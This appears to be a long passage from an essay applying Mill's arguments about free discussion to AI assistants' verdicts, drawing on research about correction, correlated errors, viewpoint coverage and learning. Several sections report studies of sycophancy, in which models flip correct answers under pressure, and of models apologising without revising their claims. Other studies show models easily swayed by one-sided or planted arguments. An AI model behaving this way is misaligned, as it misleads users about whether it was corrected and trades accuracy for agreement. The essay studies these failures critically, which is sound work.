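How the models held firm is more worrying. They validated the user in 85% of replies, by apologising, praising or expressing agreement, and openly resisted in only 2%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model left its claim unchanged. Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. These users would wrongly believe that the means of correction had worked.

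Models gave reasons for their position in 56% of replies but named a specific source in only 12%, so users seldom had much to check. When a user attacked the basis of a recommendation, for example by calling it baseless, models kept the recommendation more often than under other challenges. They may have had good grounds for keeping it, but a user can't check that without a source.

Models referred users to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of their replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice. A referral is one way to keep an assistant's answer open to correction, because a doctor can contradict it. The rate averaged only about 14% across the politics questions, where no profession has the standing that doctors have in medicine. If someone asks whether the law should permit assisted dying, for example, an assistant can't simply refer them to the relevant expert.

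The opposite failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Alnasser and colleagues trace the research on it to work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found it across models trained on human ratings of their answers. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and models learn this preference from the ratings. In a 2024 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, older models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when the user merely asked whether they were sure, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%.

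When a sycophantic assistant changes its answer because someone objects, the change doesn't show who was right, though it makes the assistant look correctable. If a user insists that the MMR vaccine causes autism and the assistant comes to agree, the user has lost a source of correction, and the assistant's agreement seems to support the false claim. Mill's condition requires judgement that responds to reasons, so an assistant that gives in to pressure fails it, as does one that never changes its answer.

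Models differ widely in how often they abandon their claims. In the Edinburgh study, GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. The differences did not follow the models' general ability, which suggests that they depend on how developers train the models.

Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, make the same distinction between revising an answer because new evidence warrants it and revising it under pressure. They tested seven open models, one of them at two settings, with 90 philosophical challenges. In one, the model first considers the statement that its commitment to avoiding harm is stable. The user then cites Daniel Dennett to argue that this commitment is only a story constructed after the fact, and asks whether this changes the model's position. Models conceded at least partly on 23% to 87% of the challenges, depending on the model, but none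 conceded completely on more than about 12%.

Some of these retreats may have been reasonable, because the challenges contain real philosophical arguments and a thoughtful person might qualify their position on hearing one. It is also hard to judge which replies amount to giving way. Two human readers agreed on only 70% of the replies they both marked. The test does show that a model's steadiness under one challenge is a poor guide to how it responds to the next. Nemotron gave way least often at first, but it most often retreated further when the user added a second argument.

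### What happens when someone supplies arguments

*MillStone*, the benchmark inspired by Mill, comes closer to his idea of correction because it gives models actual arguments. Its creators, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov, took 517 arguments in favour and 498 against from a website run by the Encyclopaedia Britannica. They first recorded which side each model took when given no arguments. Then they supplied arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

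Many of the models began with firm opinions. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it saw any arguments. Five models answered questions on all 107 issues. The other four answered questions on only ten, which Triedman and Shmatikov chose because the first five disagreed about them, so the percentage mostly describes the first five.

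The arguments could greatly change the models' answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. After reading only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and after reading only arguments against, it opposed it 97% of the time. The larger Llama 3.1 model, given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, an American health-care law, always took the side against it. When the researchers added one argument in favour, it took that side in fewer than 7% of its answers.

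Mill wanted people to yield to good arguments. A model whose stance moves when it reads arguments has part of what he wanted, but the benchmark varies the number of arguments on each side without grading their quality. A model that simply follows whichever side has more text would also look open-minded. The health-care result is hard to explain as a careful weighing of reasons, since a single favourable argument overcame several unfavourable ones. Triedman and Shmatikov describe their score as a measure of how easily someone could manipulate a model's opinions.

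The models were also inconsistent in how they responded to arguments. Every model tested on the full set of issues had some on which even one-sided arguments did not change its stance. On a few issues, the stance moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. The small Llama 3.1 model became 12 percentage points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against it. Claude Opus 4 often declined to take sides on subjects such as gun control, but stopped declining once it had arguments to read, even evenly balanced ones.

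All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. The Edinburgh study tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but gave them contradictions without arguments, so it can't show whether the newer ones weigh reasons any better.

### How far a correction travels

Suppose an economist persuades an assistant that it has misdescribed the research on the minimum wage. The assistant admits the error and gives a better answer, but the next person to ask will probably still get the old answer.

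Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, and a conversation does not change them. The model takes account of the economist's objection because her words are part of its input, but a new conversation starts without them. Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, but the notes affect only that user. Developers may train later models on collected conversations, though nobody outside the company can usually tell whether a particular correction was included.

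When a newspaper prints a correction, every reader can see it, and an editor who fixes a Wikipedia article fixes it for later readers. A user who corrects an assistant in conversation normally helps only themselves, so a thousand users may each have to find the same mistake. It is mostly the developer who can correct the mistake for everyone who relies on the model.

Assistants that search the web offer a better route. If the economist publishes her criticism and the assistant finds it, the assistant can use her argument in every conversation on the subject without any change to the model. *MillStone* suggests that this could work, since one contrary document was sometimes enough to change a model's stance. But anyone who wants to plant a bad argument can use the same route. Correction also depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and people are less likely to notice a mistake when it appears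 in all their sources.

### Errors that everyone shares

People usually discover that a source is wrong because another source disagrees with it. This works only if the two make different mistakes. When sources tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way, which is called correlated error, even a careful user who asks several assistants the same question can be misled.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make the same mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came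 from different companies and had different designs. So as models improve, a second model may become less useful for checking the first, even though each makes fewer mistakes.

Agreement on a disputed question can't always be called an error, because there may be no accepted answer to judge it against. In *MillStone*, the five models tested on every issue were nearly unanimous, and firmly on one side, on 21 of the 107 issues, including employer vaccine mandates, bans on books in schools, and whether golf is a sport. This is evidence of shared opinion, but the models may all be right, or the questions may have no right answer. On 12 other issues, at least two models were more than 80 percentage points apart, so the models are far from uniform.

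Errors that the leading assistants share are easiest to find on the questions where they matter least. Researchers can check an answer about the MMR vaccine against the evidence, so people would soon notice a model that got it wrong. A shared mistake about the minimum wage could go unnoticed, because nobody can check the answer in the same way.

A worked example shows what people lose when they replace several independent sources with a single one that is equally accurate. Imagine five advisers who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the chance of that is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five are right:

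10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

So the majority is right 94.2% of the time. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, which leaves at least one of them right 99.97% of the time.

If one shared source that is right 94.2% of the time replaces the five advisers, anyone who used to follow the majority does exactly as well as before. Over 10,000 questions, the majority would be wrong about 579 times, and so would the shared source. But on 576 of the 579 questions that the majority got wrong, at least one adviser had the right answer and could have argued for it. When the shared source is wrong, nobody who relies on it has the right answer. All five advisers are wrong together on only one question in 3,125, so the shared source would have to be wrong no more often than that to match them.

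The example assumes that all five advisers are equally good, that every question is equally hard for them, and that they do not influence one another. Real advisers often read the same newspapers and went to the same universities. Suppose that on half the questions all five repeat a common view, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently. Having five advisers then helps much less.

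| Who answers | Majority or source is right | Nobody is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent advisers | 94.2% | 0.03% |
| Five advisers who share a view on half the questions | 87.1% | 10.0% |
| One shared source | 94.2% | 5.8% |

In the middle case, the shared source is better on both counts. The loss of independent judgement is therefore serious only where people exercised it before. If the people who now consult an assistant about the minimum wage would otherwise have repeated what their party or newspaper told them, society has lost less than the first calculation implies. Mill complained of the same habit in people who trust "the world".

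The example also does not show how anyone would recognise the adviser who is right. The five advisers disagree on about 67% of questions, and when they do, the minority is right only about 9% of the time. Someone who followed dissenters just because they dissented would usually be misled. A correct minority is valuable only if its members can give their reasons to people who will listen and can tell good reasons from bad ones, which is why Mill asked for discussion as well as a variety of opinions.

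Individuals may also have good reason to prefer the shared source, since few people have five independent advisers. Someone who asks one friend who is right 80% of the time would make 2,000 mistakes over the 10,000 questions, compared with 579 if they asked the shared source instead. Each person who switches gains, and the loss appears only when nearly everyone has switched and the source is wrong, so no single user has much reason to prevent it.

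In the calculation, the shared source answers only yes or no. If it also gave arguments, including the strongest objection to each answer, its users would still be wrong on the same 579 questions. But on some of those questions the objection they had read would be correct, so they would already have the reason to change their minds.

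## Does a confident verdict leave out part of the truth?

In the example of the five advisers, every answer was simply right or wrong. Mill thought that disputes about morals and politics are seldom like that. In his partial-truth argument, he describes a "commoner case" in which opposing doctrines "share the truth between them". When an AI sides with the better doctrine in such a dispute, its verdict may be accurate and still leave out something the user needed to know.

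### The commoner case

Mill thought that people tend to see one side of a question and neglect the other. In *On Liberty* he argues that this happens even when opinion improves. A new doctrine ought to add its truth to the old one, but it usually replaces it instead. The change counts as progress because the new partial truth suits the needs of the time better, though people lose sight of the old one.

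Mill's main example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation, modern science and modern literature, and believed themselves far superior to the ancients. Rousseau attacked all this. Mill thought the admirers' views contained more truth than Rousseau's and much less error. But Rousseau had seen things they missed, such as the worth of a simple life and the demoralising effect of an artificial society. Someone in 1760 who asked whether civilisation had improved human life, and was told simply that it had, would have received the better answer without learning what Rousseau had seen.

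Mill wrote that healthy political life needs both a party of order and a party of progress. Each is useful because of what the other lacks, and each keeps the other "within the limits of reason and sanity". He saw the same pattern in the disputes between property and equality, competition and co-operation, and liberty and discipline. On such questions, he thought that if either opinion deserves special encouragement, it is the one in the minority at that time and place, because it represents interests that most people are neglecting. This is a reason to give the minority opinion more attention, whether or not it is closer to the truth.

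Mill thought bystanders gain most from a conflict of opinions, but they need to hear both sides, because few people can judge a question well when only one side has an advocate. Someone who reads a bare verdict on an unfamiliar subject is a bystander who has heard only one side.

Mill limits these claims. He says that a silenced error "may, and very commonly does" contain some truth, not that it always does. His remark that popular opinions are seldom the whole truth is about subjects "not palpable to sense", which nobody can settle by looking. He excludes mathematics, and he ties the need for opposing voices to "the existing state of human intellect", which leaves open whether a better intellect could do without them.

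### Opinions and statements of fact

The political theorist Peter Niesen finds a further limit in *Speech, truth and liberty* (2019). He argues that Mill gave nearly absolute protection to opinions but much weaker protection to statements of fact. In an 1825 essay on libel, Mill wrote that people must tolerate false opinions for the sake of true ones, because nobody can draw a line between them. He saw "no corresponding reason" to permit false statements of fact, which a court can check against the evidence. Niesen holds that Mill never withdrew this position in *On Liberty*. Someone who knowingly calls an unsafe bridge safe, for example, does not help anyone find the truth.

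Niesen counts interpretations and explanations of facts as opinions. He applies this distinction between fact and opinion to the German law against denying, endorsing or trivialising Nazi crimes. On his reading, Mill might have accepted the ban on denial, since denial is a false statement of fact, but would have protected endorsement and trivialisation as opinions.

Niesen acknowledges that most interpreters read Mill differently. In an 1865 essay, Mill also accepts that the law should protect even someone who states that two and two make ten, which counts against Niesen's reading. Niesen replies that the argument of *On Liberty* may not support such protection. Whatever Mill thought governments could ban, Niesen's distinction between opinions and statements of fact is useful here, because two opposing opinions can each contain something the other lacks, while a false statement of fact rarely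 adds anything to a true one.

Most AI verdicts on disputed questions are opinions in Niesen's sense. "Employment in the county fell by 2% after the minimum wage went up" is a statement of fact. "The rise caused job losses" is an interpretation, because something else may have caused the fall. "Moderate rises cause few job losses" summarises many such interpretations, so it can easily be only partly true.

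### Three ways to leave out part of the truth

A verdict can be accurate but incomplete because it omits the conditions under which a finding holds, leaves out a choice between values, or answers only one of several questions that can be asked in the same words. The verdict that moderate minimum wage increases do not eliminate a noticeable number of jobs is incomplete in all three ways when given alone.

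The word "moderate" implies a condition without stating it, because whether a minimum wage is moderate depends on local pay. A minimum wage of $15 an hour is half of typical pay in a city where most people earn about $30, but 83% of typical pay in a town where they earn about $18. The same law could do no harm in the city but eliminate jobs in the town, and an average would hide the difference. Suppose a rise eliminates no low-paid jobs in eight of ten equal-sized regions and 5% of them in the other two. The average loss is 1%, so "few jobs" is a fair summary of the whole country but misdescribes those two regions. An economist who insists that the rise destroyed jobs may have studied one of them, in which case the two economists share the truth between them, as Mill said.

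Deciding whether job losses are "noticeable" involves a choice between values. Suppose 1,000 people each work 1,500 hours a year at $10 an hour, and the minimum wage rises to $11. If 20 of them lose their jobs, those 20 lose a total of $300,000 a year, while the other 980 gain $1.47 million. Anyone who cares most about the total earnings of low-paid workers will call this a success. Someone who accepts the same figures but gives priority to the worst off may not, because 20 people now earn nothing. An assistant that describes the 20 jobs as too few to notice has chosen between these values without telling the user.

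"Cost jobs" can also mean that fewer people will have work, that people will work fewer hours, that teenagers will struggle to find a first job, or that employers will create fewer jobs over the next decade. If every employer cuts the working week from 40 hours to 36, nobody becomes unemployed but the amount of paid work falls by 10%. A correct verdict about the number of people in work would mislead a user who was worried about hours.

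An assistant could repair all three omissions and still give a verdict:

> Raising the minimum wage probably eliminates few jobs if the new minimum stays well below typical local pay. The risk grows as the minimum gets closer to typical pay, and employers may cut hours or hire fewer teenagers even if they don't dismiss anyone. Whether higher pay for most low-paid workers justifies others losing their jobs depends on your priorities.

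This answer is shorter than the median Google summary in Pew's sample, so lack of space is a poor excuse for the omissions. It also differs from an argued verdict, which includes a reply to the strongest objection. That reply is suitable when the opponent is mistaken, but when the opponent is partly right, the assistant has to change its conclusion.

### Vaccines and assisted dying

The same search finds little missing when an assistant says that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. The verdict would leave out a condition if the vaccine caused autism in some group of children, but researchers who have looked for a link have found none. The verdict also doesn't depend on a choice between values. A person who cares most about parents' freedom and a person who cares most about public health should draw the same conclusion from the evidence, even if they disagree about whether schools should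 require the vaccine. And the question has one clear meaning, unlike the question of whether vaccines are safe, which also covers side effects such as fever.

Claims about causes are interpretations, so Niesen's distinction does not by itself put the vaccine question beyond dispute. But in natural science, Mill asked that someone show why the rival explanation fails, and researchers have done that here. Parents who suspect the vaccine can correctly point out that the first signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive it. An assistant that mentions this can explain why the belief is tempting, but the answer to whether the vaccine causes autism is still no.

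A verdict on assisted dying can leave out far more. Suppose an assistant says the law should let doctors help seriously ill patients end their lives. "Seriously ill" might describe someone with two weeks to live or someone who could live for decades. The case for the law may depend on whether patients can get good pain relief, and on who checks that nobody has pressured them. The assistant has also ranked a patient's own choice above the protection of people who might feel obliged to die, or assumed that the law can secure both. And the user may have been asking something else, such as whether a doctor may give the drug or only prescribe it, or whether ending one's life this way is ever right. Someone can think a dying friend made the right decision and still oppose a law that would apply to everyone.

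The two sides in this dispute resemble Mill's parties of order and progress. Supporters of the law think of a patient who is suffering and sure of their decision, while opponents think of one who feels like a burden to the family. There are patients of both kinds, and a one-word answer leaves out one of them.

### Could a model be the impartial mind?

Mill relied on partisan conflict, which he called a "rough process", because very few people have minds "sufficiently capacious and impartial" to combine opposing truths correctly. A language model might meet that standard. Developers train it on text from all sides of most public disputes, far more than any partisan could read, and it has no party or career to protect. If it can combine the opposing truths, users may not need to hear the partisans argue.

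Some evidence suggests that models do combine views. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025), Lake, Choi and Durrett examined what happens when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. They found that the assistant's answers vary less from one attempt to the next, but that much of the lost variety was irrelevant or unhelpful material. The assistant's longer answers brought together information that the raw model had scattered over several answers.

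In *Coleridge*, an essay on the poet and philosopher, Mill wrote that even eminent thinkers seldom give each partial truth its proper weight, and that if a teacher did, the disciples would not keep that balance. A model that weighs both sides of the minimum-wage dispute perfectly and then answers "no" has the same problem, because the user receives only the conclusion. So the impartial-mind reply can defend a verdict only if the answer includes the conditions and value choices behind it.

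*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that confident answers usually contain the whole truth. The paper uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model is given a word with several legitimate meanings and settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide. One example is an American insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". The word can mean improving how land looks, maintaining plants or altering the ground, and the case depended on which meaning applied. A judge asked ChatGPT, and its answer was an unqualified yes, but differently worded prompts could produce the opposite answer.

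Two of the harms they list match omissions in the minimum-wage verdict. "Loss of alternatives" means the user never learns of the other reasonable readings, as when an assistant answers a question about hours as if it were about the number of people in work. "Normative smuggling" means the model replaces the user's values with its own and presents the result as neutral. If an employer asks which applicant is most qualified, the model has to weigh leadership against productivity, and may not mention that it did.

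People also settle ambiguous questions all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often must choose one meaning to be useful. They think models deserve special concern because so many people question the same system, tend to treat its reply as final, and have no procedure for appealing it. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often ambiguity collapse happens.

Other researchers have tested whether models are impartial. *MillStone* found that models started with one-sided positions on many issues. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models leaned left and liberal by default. Most would argue for more extreme left-liberal views, but would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions or for socially liberal, economically right-wing ones. Later versions of Meta's Llama models would argue for a wider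 range of positions, covering about half of the political space. On the minimum wage, a model that argues poorly for free markets is likely to leave out the part of the truth that supporters of a higher minimum most need to hear.

### How much of the range do answers cover?

The Overton window is the range of views that people find acceptable at a given time. Researchers call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it presents all the reasonable views within that range. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how close eight models came to giving such answers, using 60 questions that facts alone cannot settle. Fifteen were about American politics, and the rest covered subjects such as religion, relationships and raising children.

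The researchers recruited 1,208 people representative of the American population by age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, rated how well each model's answer represented that opinion, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's score on a question is the fraction of viewpoints its answer covers, so an answer that covers two out of six scores 0.33.

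| Answers scored | Score when every viewpoint counts equally | Score when viewpoints count by number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint covered per question (the most common one, in the last column) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Best answers from all eight models combined | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The average model covered about two in five viewpoints. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints, and the other covered two. The benchmark had no question about the minimum wage, but on tariffs, another question of economic policy, no model covered more than three of eleven viewpoints. When each viewpoint is weighted by how many people hold it, the average model did worse than an answer that satisfied only the people with the most common view, though the impartial mind should have done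 much better.

Combining the eight models raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69, which supports Mill's preference for several voices over one. A user who consults several assistants may find views that a single one would leave out, even though models often share their errors. Still, nearly a third of the viewpoints did not appear in any model's answer.

The low scores show that models leave out many views, but they measure whether people felt represented, not how much truth an answer left out. A person who holds a false belief may feel unrepresented by an excellent answer. The viewpoints also overlap, since participants approved of 49% of the statements they voted on from outside their own group. With as many as 19 viewpoints on a single question, a perfect score would often require a very long answer, and perhaps a worse one.

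A politically neutral answer may still leave out many viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted the models' answers were. The models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. Only seven models appeared in both studies, so this could easily be chance. But the link is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can avoid offending anyone while leaving out most of what people on either side think.

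All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used another AI model to predict how people would rate three newer models on the political questions. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored 0.33 and 0.35, about as well as the better of the original eight, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven. Developers have replaced these models too, so the results may not describe current assistants, but they suggest that coverage does not automatically improve as models become more capable.

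Models can cover more perspectives when developers train them to. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models with rewards for matching more of the perspectives on a reference list and for not repeating themselves. One model with three billion parameters initially scored 16.6 out of 100 for how well its answers matched the list. Asking it for several perspectives raised the score to 27.2, and training raised it to 46.7 even without such a request. Low coverage is therefore partly a result of how developers train models. But the rewards depended on matching a list, so the method is limited by the quality of that list.

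A model's coverage also depends on what the user says. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, checked models' answers against the separate claims people made in about 1,200 Reddit discussions. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. The paper's reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are not typical of the public, but the result fits what other researchers have found about sycophancy. Mill would have wanted the reverse. Someone who says that the minimum wage destroys jobs probably knows that side of the case already, and most needs to hear the other.

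Models may well have the capacity that Mill thought rare, but the evidence does not show that they use it impartially. A user who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the model was impartial.

### Is there some truth in every error?

Mill's argument may seem to rule out direct answers even to settled questions. If every error contains some truth, an assistant would have to search flat-Earth theories for what they got right before it could say that the Earth is round. An assistant that took this seriously would qualify every answer so heavily that users learned nothing from it.

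But Mill did not claim that every error contains some truth, and his argument is weakest where people can check the answer directly. He also gave Rousseau a hearing while saying he was mostly wrong, which shows that hearing an opinion does not mean giving it equal weight. An assistant can also say which side is nearer the truth and add what the other side has noticed.

We can use the three kinds of omission to decide what to add to a verdict. A point from the losing side belongs there if it changes when the verdict holds, what values the verdict depends on, or which question it answers. For example, the verdict should mention that employers may cut hours, because that affects what "few jobs" means to a worker. Explaining the age at which signs of autism appear may help a worried parent, but the answer about vaccines is the same with or without it, so an assistant that left it out would not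 have given a partial truth.

Researchers who study coverage, the share of all defensible views that an answer includes, face the same problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends also measuring validity, the share of the views in an answer that are defensible. If a question has five defensible views, an answer that lists all five along with five baseless ones has 100% coverage but only 50% validity. A model that found some truth in every error would do well on coverage and badly on validity.

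Someone still has to decide which views are defensible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt a definition that counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. By the second criterion, the claim that vaccines cause autism would be reasonable wherever enough people believed it. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing questions that facts cannot settle, but an assistant has to answer whatever people ask.

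An assistant that uses its own judgement, rather than popularity, to decide which views to include may leave out too many. If it dismisses an unpopular argument about assisted dying as worthless, it may be making the same mistake as Rousseau's critics, and its users will not know what they have missed. Mill's preference for the minority view is a useful corrective on such questions, because an assistant is most likely to overlook views that few people have written about.

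## Does being told the right answer produce dead dogma?

If an assistant's verdicts were always true, left out nothing important and stayed open to correction, Mill's fallibility and partial-truth arguments would give no reason to object to them. His dead-dogma argument still might, because it assumes that the received opinion is true. It is about what happens to people who hold a true opinion but never hear it disputed.

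### Losing the grounds

In *On Liberty*, Mill describes people who think it is enough to accept the truth without doubting it, even if they know none of the reasons for it and could not answer the most superficial objection. Such a belief may collapse at "the slightest semblance of an argument". Mill thought that even if it survived every attack, it would be only a prejudice that happened to be correct, and that holding it this way "is not knowing the truth".

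To know a disputed truth in Mill's sense, a person needs the reasons for it, the objections to it and the replies to those objections. Wherever people can differ, the truth depends on weighing two sets of reasons against each other, so someone who has heard only one set cannot tell which is stronger and ought to suspend judgement. If they believe anyway, they are trusting an authority or following their inclinations. Mill thought this was true of ninety-nine in a hundred educated people, including many who could argue fluently for their opinions.

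A parent who knows in this sense that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism can point to the studies that found no link. They also know the objection that signs of autism often appear around the age of vaccination, and can reply that the signs would appear then even without the vaccine. An answer that includes the reasoning gives the parent the evidence, the objection and the reply in brief, while one that states only the conclusion gives them none of these. Mill doubted, though, that people can learn an objection properly from someone who rejects it.

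### Losing the meaning

Mill thought doctrines typically follow the same course. The people who first hold a doctrine have to fight for it, so they know what it means and how it differs from its rivals. Eventually it either wins or stops spreading, and the controversy dies down. Later generations inherit the doctrine instead of adopting it, and remember little of it except the words.

Mill's main example is the Christianity of his own time. Christians sincerely believed that the poor are blessed, that they should not judge others, and that someone who loses a cloak should give away their coat as well. Yet he thought that not one in a thousand guided their conduct by these maxims. They followed the customs of their country, class or profession, and looked to their neighbours to see how far to go in obeying Christ. They believed the maxims "as people believe what they have always heard lauded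 and never discussed". Mill thought the early Christians, who had enemies, must have understood them far better. He also noticed that doctrines peculiar to one sect keep more of their force than those all sects share, partly, he thought, because believers have to defend them more often.

Mill's example of Christians neglecting the rule to give away their coats is weaker evidence than he made it sound. Giving away a coat is expensive, and people neglect demanding rules even when they debate them constantly. The early Christians were also mostly converts, who probably took the religion more seriously because they had chosen it at some risk. Mill accepted that there were several causes. Someone could agree that inherited beliefs often lose their force and still doubt that a lack of argument is the cause.

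The example does give us a way to test whether a belief still has meaning for a person, by asking whether it affects what they do or expect. Someone who believes that moderate minimum-wage rises eliminate few jobs should be surprised if heavy job losses follow a small rise. They should also see that they can't infer much from this belief about a very large rise in a poor town. A person who repeats the sentence but would do neither is like Mill's Christians.

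### A loss that needs no censor

Mill thought proverbs lose their meaning just as creeds do, even though no law protects them from criticism. Everybody repeats them, but most people learn what they mean only through painful experience. He blamed the human tendency to "leave off thinking about a thing when it is no longer doubtful". Censorship can remove doubt, but so can winning the argument or getting a confident answer from a trusted source.

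The dead dogma argument is unusual among objections to AI verdicts because more accurate assistants could make the problem worse. People who catch an assistant making mistakes have a reason to check its answers and ask what supports them, but they would have no such reason if it were always right.

Mill saw the same risk in ordinary education. A person who learns everything from teachers or books, he wrote, "is under no compulsion to hear both sides". An assistant that answers correctly is no worse in this respect than a good textbook.

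An assistant's user also differs from someone who inherits a creed. Mill's believers, as a community, lost grounds for their beliefs that an earlier generation had. Someone who asks an assistant about the minimum wage for the first time has no grounds to lose. A correct answer without reasons harms them only if they would otherwise have learned the reasons, for instance by reading two articles that disagreed. If they would never have looked into the question, they gain a true belief without losing anything.

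Mill also granted that agreement on the truth is good. He imagined someone asking whether part of mankind must stay in error so that the rest can understand the truth, and replied, "I affirm no such thing." He thought that people will dispute fewer doctrines as they improve, and that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths nobody contests. He called the loss of debate "no trifling drawback", but said it doesn't outweigh the benefit of agreement.

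By this reasoning, it would be better if everyone accepted that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, even if few could explain why. So the dead-dogma argument gives an assistant no reason to withhold a correct verdict, though it does give a reason to add a substitute for the missing debate. Mill wanted teachers to invent a "contrivance" for this purpose, with Socrates's questioning as his model. But he welcomed growing agreement only when the opinion is true, and called it "dangerous and noxious" when the opinion is wrong. If everyone came to agree about the minimum wage, nobody yet knows whether the shared opinion would be wrong.

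### What people retain after an AI answer

Mill had no experiments to support his claims about learning. Researchers have now run many experiments on people who learn with AI, and the results conflict.

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants and published them in 2025 as *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either ChatGPT or a Google search, then wrote the advice. Across the experiments, people who learned from AI spent less time learning, said they had learned less, and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers who didn't know which tool the writer had used found this advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

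Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary, to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given people less to learn from. The people who read the summary still developed shallower knowledge. In another experiment, adding live web links to the AI's answers did not help. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad explains that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to open the sources. She thinks searching teaches people more because they have to choose pages, read them and combine the information themselves. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) had earlier reported a similar trade-off among students, who made less mental effort with a language model than with a search engine but inquired less deeply.

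People may know more than they put into a note to an imaginary friend. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that participants were paid the same regardless of how good their advice was, though the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to them personally. How to grow vegetables is also hardly disputed, so the experiments show little about whether people learn objections and replies.

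Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool, and the other could use none. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test without help. The group with AI averaged 63.5% and the other group 56.3%, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary). A week later the difference had shrunk to 3.9 percentage points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068).

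The students also wrote a second essay at that point, again without help. Those who had been allowed to use AI the week before (about 70% of them did) scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on their use of evidence and examples. Using evidence well is closer to what Mill meant by knowing the grounds of an opinion than answering a multiple-choice question is. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the difference on that test, but nobody broke the rules a week later.

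Differences in study time may explain much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Melumad and Yun let people stop whenever they liked, and those with AI stopped sooner. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and both groups used nearly all of it. An AI may teach people well while they keep working but also tempt them to stop early. Outside a laboratory nobody makes them continue, and receiving a verdict on their question gives them an obvious place to stop.

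It also seems to matter whether people use the AI to explain things or to do the work. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to classify the students who had AI. They found that 61% worked with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, 9% had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI in the first session, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This group was very small, and its members chose how to use the AI, so they may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

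Other researchers have found larger losses when the AI does the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who wrote a program with AI scored 0.41 on a recall quiz, compared with 0.53 for students who wrote one without it. The gap was the same two days later, when 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. According to Acemoglu et al. (2026), Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) reported that people who wrote with ChatGPT remembered their own arguments less well. This is close to Mill's first stage, in which people keep a conclusion but lose the reasons for it.

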